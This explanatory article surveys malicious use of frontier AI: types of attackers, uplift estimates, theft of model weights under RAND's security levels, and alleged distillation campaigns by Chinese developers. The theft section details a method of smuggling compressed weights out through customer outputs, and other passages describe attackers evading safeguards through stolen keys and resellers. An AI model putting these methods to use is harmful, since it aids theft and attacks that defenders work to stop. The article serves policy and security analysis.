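# Misuse of advanced AI by malicious actors: theft, weapons, warfare and social order

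## What does it mean for AI to fall into hostile hands?

Misuse of AI here means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to harm others or to take power unlawfully. Researchers call those who do this malicious actors. Current systems can write software, explain laboratory methods, imitate voices and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and each of these abilities has harmful uses as well as good ones.

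Malicious actors get hold of AI by several routes. Many open an account, as any customer would. Some use a stolen account, some download a model that its developer has given away, and a capable thief might copy a private model. How much of what they do others can see or stop depends on the route and on how developers build and store these systems.

### How developers build a frontier model, and how people reach it

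A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model works through this data. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training program slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the model's simple computing units. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, or a program checks them, and further adjustment makes the better answers more likely. At this stage developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

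A model's finished weights are numbers stored in computer files, and they hold the model's abilities. Producing them from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs very little, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model.

Most leading developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers. People use the model through a website or app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which identifies a paying customer by a secret key. The company can inspect a request, block an answer or close an account. These checks, along with the trained refusals, make up the model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the files, run them and alter them. This lets small firms adapt a model they could never afford to train, and lets outside researchers examine it. But the developer can no longer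 see what people ask, a user can remove the refusals with some further training, and nobody can recall the files once they are public.

A malicious actor can get advice from a chatbot, but an AI agent can also do the work. Developers connect the agent's model to tools such as a web browser and a store of notes, and let it plan, act, read the result and try again over many steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which develops the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out the attack or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners.

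### Misuse, accidents and models with aims of their own

A lot of the harm AI causes is unintended. For example, a medical system can injure a patient by giving bad advice. Bengio and colleagues class such failures as malfunctions, along with loss of control, in which an AI system operates and nobody can stop it. They treat malicious use as a separate category.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that country has hostile aims of its own, the problem is autonomy. If it does whatever it is told, like a country of mercenaries, the problem is who hires it. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably may reduce the danger of a model acting on its own aims, but it does nothing by itself about misuse, because a perfectly obedient model would also obey a terrorist.

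Some cases are borderline. If an employee trains a hidden loyalty into a model, the model might later appear to be pursuing its own ends, but this counts as misuse because a person intended the harm.

Writers also disagree about how broadly to define "misuse". Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, applies it to any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including a slow social decay that nobody wanted. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, consider only deliberate attacks on the security of people, groups or societies, which excludes mass unemployment and careless races between competitors. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about defence because it separates accidents from attacks, in which an enemy studies the safeguards and changes tactics.

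### Who the malicious actors are

Lone attackers may act from grievance, ideology or a wish for notoriety. They usually have little money, no specialist training and nobody to ask when something goes wrong. Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale, since someone able to release a plague has probably spent years earning a doctorate and has a career to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. AI might give ordinary lone attackers the patient, expert instruction they lack.

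Terrorist groups tend to be more persistent than lone attackers and to have more people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. But Amodei notes that neither the cult nor the best-known skilled lone attackers used a contagious agent, because they could not make or obtain one. They lacked specialist knowledge, some of which AI might supply.

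Criminals mostly want money, and they are short of skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues illustrate this with phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or funds. A generic message can go to millions of people but fools very few. A message that mentions the victim's job and friends works much better, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. If AI does that work, including in languages the criminal does not speak, more people become worth attacking.

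States have more resources than other malicious actors and already employ experts, but AI lets each expert do more. They want secrets, military advantage and, in some cases, tighter control of their own citizens. Anthropic describes one operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI for much of the work, from building tools to sorting stolen data. Amodei points out that autocrats can also lack willing subordinates, because people sometimes refuse to carry out orders.

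Insiders already have legitimate access, which is what outsiders work hardest to get. They may act for money, out of resentment or under pressure from a foreign government. They often lack an accomplice or skills outside their own job, and an AI agent could make up for either. At an AI company, an insider might also copy a model's weights or tamper with its training.

It can be hard to tell whether an attacker works for a state. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who probed foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They might have been working for a state, hoping to work for one, or building a portfolio. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. Its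 account is good evidence that such operations exist, but it is little help in estimating how common they are, because the company sees only the use of its own models and published the most notable cases.

### Uplift

How much AI matters to a malicious actor depends on uplift, which is how much more the actor can do with AI than with the other means available. An answer that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook and can follow it, but it might help a beginner a good deal if the AI adapts it to their mistakes.

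Experimenters measure uplift by giving people the same task with and without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports such a study of hacking, in which AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain of tasks by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but that result was not statistically significant. The 18-point gain may not hold for difficult tasks, because beginners have the most to gain on easy ones.

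Directly testing whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons could itself break the law, so researchers often use harmless tasks that need similar skills. The baseline for judging a new model's risk also shifts as other models are released. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new open-weight model may add only a little risk beyond the models already in circulation, but that many small additions can add up to a large increase.

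### A worked example

It is tempting to assume that uplift matters most for experts, who are closest to succeeding. Some arithmetic shows when that is true. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks the effect of AI on an attack into four quantities, and multiplying them gives the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

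The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 untrained people want to carry out a very destructive attack, and 1 in 100 of them tries each year. That makes 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Suppose ten trained specialists want to do the same, and one of them tries each year, with a 1 in 20 chance of success. If every successful attack does the same amount of harm, we only need to count successes.

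| Invented case | Untrained: successes per year | Specialists: successes per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| AI triples the untrained chance | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| AI doubles the specialists' chance | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.101 |
| AI multiplies the untrained chance by 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| As in the row above, but only 10 untrained people try | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

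Without AI, specialists account for nearly all the risk, and the world can expect one successful attack about every 20 years. When AI makes untrained people 100 times more likely to succeed, the expected gap shrinks to about seven years, and untrained people account for two thirds of the risk, even though 999 in 1,000 of their attempts still fail. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within ten years rises from about 40% to about 78%.

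Tripling an untrained person's chance of success, by contrast, hardly changes the total. Amodei writes in his essay that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. How alarming that is depends on who the AI was helping and how likely they were to succeed without it. A tripling could matter a lot for a nearly competent biologist and very little for a complete beginner.

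The last row of the table concerns the number of people who try, which is the subject of much of the disagreement. Amodei raises what he considers the best objection to his view, that an attack may become possible without anyone choosing to attempt it. A biological attack might take months of patient work, could infect the attacker and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He replies that committed terrorists do have patience, and that one person with a rare motive is enough. Brundage and colleagues give a reason to expect more attempts, which is that attackers who can stay anonymous and far from their victims may feel fewer inhibitions. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many people would try, and experiments cannot supply one because they measure how many volunteers can complete a task, not how many people would want to.

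### How the idea developed

People worried about dangerous technology in private hands before modern AI existed. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could allow small groups to cause mass destruction, because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need large facilities or rare materials.

Brundage and colleagues analysed how that general fear applies to AI. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and Amodei was one of its 26 authors. They expected AI to change threats in three ways. Familiar attacks would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. New attacks would appear, such as drone swarms that no human team could steer, or attacks that exploit flaws in AI systems. And the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. Many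 of their scenarios feature specialised machines, including a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry. Anyone can now rent a single general-purpose model with several of the abilities they worried about, including writing persuasive messages and finding software flaws.

Eight years later, Bengio and colleagues had incidents to assess as well as forecasts. Their report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides malicious use into manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal content such as fraud. They found AI-assisted fraud and hacking well documented, but were unsure how much practical obstacles still hinder people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. Several developers had nonetheless added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.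 The report's evidence stops in December 2025, before most of the operations in Anthropic's account.

Amodei's essay, which came out shortly before that report, distinguishes misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power. The first involves people who want to kill or wreck, and the arithmetic above describes it fairly well. The second is more likely to involve a government or a large company, and he considers it probably the greater worry. Such an actor benefits mainly from having better AI than everyone else, so much of the advantage cancels out if all rivals have equally good systems. By contrast, a weapon that kills indiscriminately is just as deadly even if other people could have made it too.

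## Could an advanced AI model be stolen?

To steal a frontier model, a thief needs to copy its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) explains why they are a better target than anything else a developer owns. Training data often comes from public sources, and an engineer could memorise a description of the model's design, but a rival with both would still have to pay for the training. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

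The size of a large model's weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. The files take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for unusually large transfers. Hardly any employees need to read all the files, because most work with a model only requires its answers. The developer can also keep the weights on a few machines and let staff use them only through restricted software.

### Getting the file out

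Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long it would take to smuggle out a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. They assume that a hacker has already broken into a server and can read the weights. The defender checks outgoing traffic and lets out only what customers would normally receive, so the hacker has to hide pieces of the weights inside answers to fake customer accounts. The time this takes is:

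days needed = size of file ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of fake accounts × share of the data that can hide something)

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, which makes a file of 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The hacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use one bit in ten. A customer who receives ten pages of text a day gets about 240,000 bits, so the hacker can remove 4.8 billion bits a day. At that rate the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Putting their other figures into the formula gives these times:

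| What each account receives per day | Full file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the hacker on any given day. Compression therefore raises the hacker's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% over 6,000 days to 83% over 188 days, at least where customers receive only text.

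The kind of output matters more than compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, because images need much more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that produces images and speech, so that only text leaves the server that holds the weights.

These times are rough estimates. The calculation keeps the daily risk at 0.1% however fast the data flows, although a hacker who sent out far more data would probably attract more attention. It also leaves out insiders, who might carry the weights away on a portable drive without using the network.

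Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL3 protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, describes these controls as "preliminary". If a theft causes an unusual flow of data, security systems can block it. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that thieves would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed, even if they had broken into much of its network.

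### How far can a thief compress a model?

Developers often shrink their models to a half or a quarter of the original size so that they cost less to run. A thief can compress a model further, because the copy does not have to work until after the theft. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with short references to a shared list of typical values, rebuilt the model from the list, and then used some extra training to repair the damage from compression.

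They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Compressing it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, roughly a fourteenth of the size, lowered its score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights that received the same repair scored 25.6%, close to guessing, so the compressed file must have kept most of the original model's knowledge.

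The evidence for more extreme compression is weaker. At about 28-fold, the closest Brown and colleagues came to the 32-fold compression in the table, the small model's score fell to 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at only about tenfold compression, although it received much less repair training. The paper's highest figures, 100-fold and above, depend on a test with a 70-billion-weight model, Llama 3. Its weights stayed close to the originals after compression, but the researchers did not check whether the model could still answer questions. Their results suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal, but nobody has shown this for a model of that size.

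Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of protecting the weights. Retraining a small model to make its weights less predictable made the file only 3–10% harder to compress. Another scheme keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that fragments stolen on different days do not fit together. A knowledgeable thief can easily undo this for one layer of the model, but recovering a whole model proved much harder. They had the most success with a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer stored that copy. The watermark survived further training intact, but they did not test whether a determined thief could remove it. Watermarks are cheap and could help investigators trace a stolen model, but they do not prevent theft.

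### The RAND scale

Smuggling data out through customer accounts is one of many possible ways to steal a model's weights. For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Most have been used in real attacks on other targets.

RAND sorts the 38 attack methods into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed passwords, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation, which copies a model's abilities from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping on protected networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or blackmail of staff. Good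 protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multi-step logins, regular software updates |
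| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outflow built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, eight layers |

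The experts estimated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each method against an average technology company. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company could therefore meet SL3 and have no protection against those eight.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Customers need to reach a commercial model over the internet at all hours, but SL5 requires developers to store the weights on a network with no outside connection. To meet both requirements, developers would need tamper-resistant hardware that lets answers out but never the weights, and RAND recommended developing it. The strongest states also stockpile zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. They can use the same zero-day in many operations, so each additional attack requires few extra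 resources. Defenders have to assume that some of their protections have already failed, which is why SL5 calls for eight layers. RAND expected that some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, might take years, and that companies would need help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research.

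The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND's highest levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. Successful state attacks often stay secret, so there is little public evidence to resolve these disagreements.

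### Where developers stand in 2026

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in 2026 after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is one outsider's judgement based on public information, and companies do not fit neatly into one level. According to the essay, Anthropic already has one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. The essay also describes Anthropic's limits on outgoing data as a step towards another SL4 measure, though the company enforces them in the network rather than in hardware.

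An SL3 rating may also mean less protection than it did in 2024. RAND defined its levels by what attackers could do, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If a criminal gang can use such a model, it will be a much stronger attacker than the gangs SL3 was designed to stop.

Developers' security promises mostly don't cover theft by the most capable states. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists protecting model weights as a shared element. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated critique, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states, and that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. Anthropic did not appear to be on schedule.

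In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not a state that designs an attack specifically for Anthropic. People in the discussion there disagree about whether the policy covers another kind of attack, so even this narrower promise is open to interpretation.

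The roadmap also shows how hard the next steps are. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and was measuring how much they slowed people's work. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it has put less effort into the physical security those environments would need. Its target for a broader round of improvements is July 2027.

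Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the expected weights. This could help against the smuggling described earlier, since Brown and colleagues cite research suggesting that such checks make it harder to hide data in a model's output. By January 2027, the company wants AI to be searching central records of all its critical development work to catch dishonest insiders.

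Other groups are trying to make SL5 possible for the whole industry. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. The SL5 Task Force is a group of about 40 people. In the talk *Security*, one of its leaders says they want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years.

Stronger technical protections may not be enough, however. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Tamper-resistant hardware for weights, which RAND had recommended two years earlier, came eighth and was still something to "design and build". Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle state attackers alone. They disclose that some of them work for firms that sell AI security and could profit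 from their recommendations, but RAND's earlier study also concluded that companies would need government help.

### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but some weights had already leaked in other ways. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required breaking into their servers.

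In October 2026 criminals got hold of some model weights by hacking Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company discovered a first intrusion on 6 October. Later that month attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach the company's billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's notice on a Chinese news site, says this data included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the data affected.

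The Fireworks case shows that hackers can reach weights through a supplier's supplier, one of the routes on RAND's list. But those weights were from customers' unfinished models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known, confirmed theft of a leading developer's frontier model.

Theft and accidents have exposed plenty of other confidential information at the leading developers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. RAND's experts generally considered insiders like him a serious danger.

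In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts this along with three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reached the model itself through access the company had given to a contractor.

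The people who gained access to Mythos could use it, but there is no report that they copied its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access. But it had restricted the model to selected users because of its hacking ability, and that restriction failed on the first day.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026 that the law classify unauthorised copying of a model's weights, as well as malicious changes to them, as a "critical safety incident".

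### What a thief would gain, and what would be missing

Criminals who only want to use a frontier model can more easily steal a customer's access to it. Google's security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Greig reports that they have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. But the developer's safeguards still apply to the thieves, and the developer can cancel the stolen access key.

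Someone who has the weights escapes all of that and, as with an open-weight model, can train away the refusals. A thief might not need to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers keep versions of their models without safeguards for testing, and sometimes train versions to be as dangerous as possible to measure the worst a user could achieve. Outsiders know little about these internal models. The essay argues that companies should list them all and protect the riskiest ones at SL4 or above, starting with those more dangerous than the company's best public model.

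Using stolen weights takes computing power. The uncompressed 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill the memory of 45 chips with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the calculations. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it would still need a dozen chips. A criminal group could perhaps rent that many, and RAND considers the cost of running a stolen model a low barrier. Running thousands or millions of copies at once would take large data centres. A state might have them, though chip export rules could limit how many.

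A stolen model would also fall behind newer ones unless the thief could improve it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that pace, an unimproved model would be three doublings behind the newest ones after a year. To keep up, the thief would need skilled researchers, more computing power and the developer's unpublished methods, or would have to steal a newer model.

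The methods used to build a model are harder to guard than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. The methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect those. A state that wants to build its own frontier models might gain more from an engineer who can explain how the developer trains its models than from a single set of weights.

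How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. A government trying to get ahead of its rivals would gain a temporary boost and then have to keep pace. A terrorist group that wanted help with one particular attack would not need to keep up, because a model that could help with the attack when it was stolen could still help years later.

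## Can an AI's abilities be copied without a break-in?

A company that cannot get a rival's model weights can still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Developers call this distillation, and they call the rival's model the teacher and the company's model the student. The student does not become an exact copy of the teacher, because it has its own weights and often a different design. How much it gains depends on which answers the company collects and how good the student already was.

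### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. The developer gathers 100,000 faulty programs, sends each one to the teacher and asks for a repair. It runs the results, keeps the repairs that work and trains the student on those. The training program goes through each answer one token at a time. It looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. In doing so it lowers this quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

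loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. After a round of training, the developer tests the student, finds which faults it still misses and asks the teacher for more repairs of those kinds of faults.

Plenty of distillation is uncontroversial. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells business customers tools for making custom models from its own, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open-weight model Olmo 3.

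CNAS objects to a narrower practice it calls adversarial distillation, in which someone collects a US model's answers on a large scale, without permission, to build models for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. This definition excludes an American start-up that uses fake accounts to copy an American rival's model.

According to CNAS, these campaigns collect four kinds of output. The first is synthetic data, which consists of tasks, scenarios and solutions that the teacher invents. It is valuable because good text on the internet is running short. The second is reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. Many US developers hide these because they can teach a student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Third, the teacher can clean the student's training material by removing duplicates and subtle errors. Fourth, it can grade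 the student's attempts at hard problems, and the grades determine which attempts are rewarded in training. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large piece of software has been correctly converted into another programming language. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the amount of text a company collects is a poor measure of how useful the grading was.

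### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges. The company traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

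By September the list had grown to seven companies, and Anthropic reported much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total; accused of secretly running a reseller |
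| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total; accused of buying other users' transcripts |

The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba sought Claude's reasoning traces and used them to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

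The totals include all traffic, only some of which was training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, and its customers thought Claude's answers came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, for instance to help build its training systems.

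Chinese companies usually reach US models through resellers known as transfer stations. These services open accounts with false identities or stolen cards and mix harvesting requests with those of ordinary customers. CNAS found that many of them route traffic through Hong Kong and Singapore, and that one, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. A company can also spread its requests across several firms that sell access to the same model, so each firm sees only part of the campaign. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it will not share their requests with the model's developer, which makes the full campaign even harder to see.

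Resellers cannot hide the text of the requests, however. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic searches for such patterns, and Claude now summarises its reasoning so that a stolen transcript is less useful. Safeguards against hacking can also help. Zhipu tried to harvest the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

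### Denials and doubts

After the White House accused Moonshot in July, China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The companies have said less. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

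In July, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its model Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on social media that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply and criticism from outside experts, who said the administration had not backed up its claim.

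Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. The dates still allow for a last round of training on Fable's answers, and for months of training on those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's September account fits the second possibility better, because it describes Moonshot harvesting from Opus, a less powerful line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable in Moonshot's case.

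The evidence that Chinese companies harvested answers from American models on a large scale is fairly strong, although the accusers are their competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that cheaper Chinese ones could displace. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that rapid Chinese progress does not prove the limits have failed, because much of that progress depends on copying. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records. But all three companies have reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic would have taken a risk by inventing the details it published.

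Whether this amounts to theft is disputed. Some of Shen's experts noted that a model's output is not copyrighted. Johnson adds that US developers built their models largely from other people's work, mostly without consent or payment, and now face lawsuits over it. However those lawsuits end, using fake identities and stolen cards may break US fraud and computer-misuse laws.

### The US response

In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US frontier models. According to The Next Web, the memorandum committed the government to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. It imposed no sanctions, and it came three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren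 (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, the last of which is not on Anthropic's list. The agencies found that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude and from the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop quotes them as saying that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

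Congress has moved more slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign entities that extract abilities from closed US models. According to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, the government could then impose financial sanctions on these entities or add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, and as of early December it does not appear to have become law.

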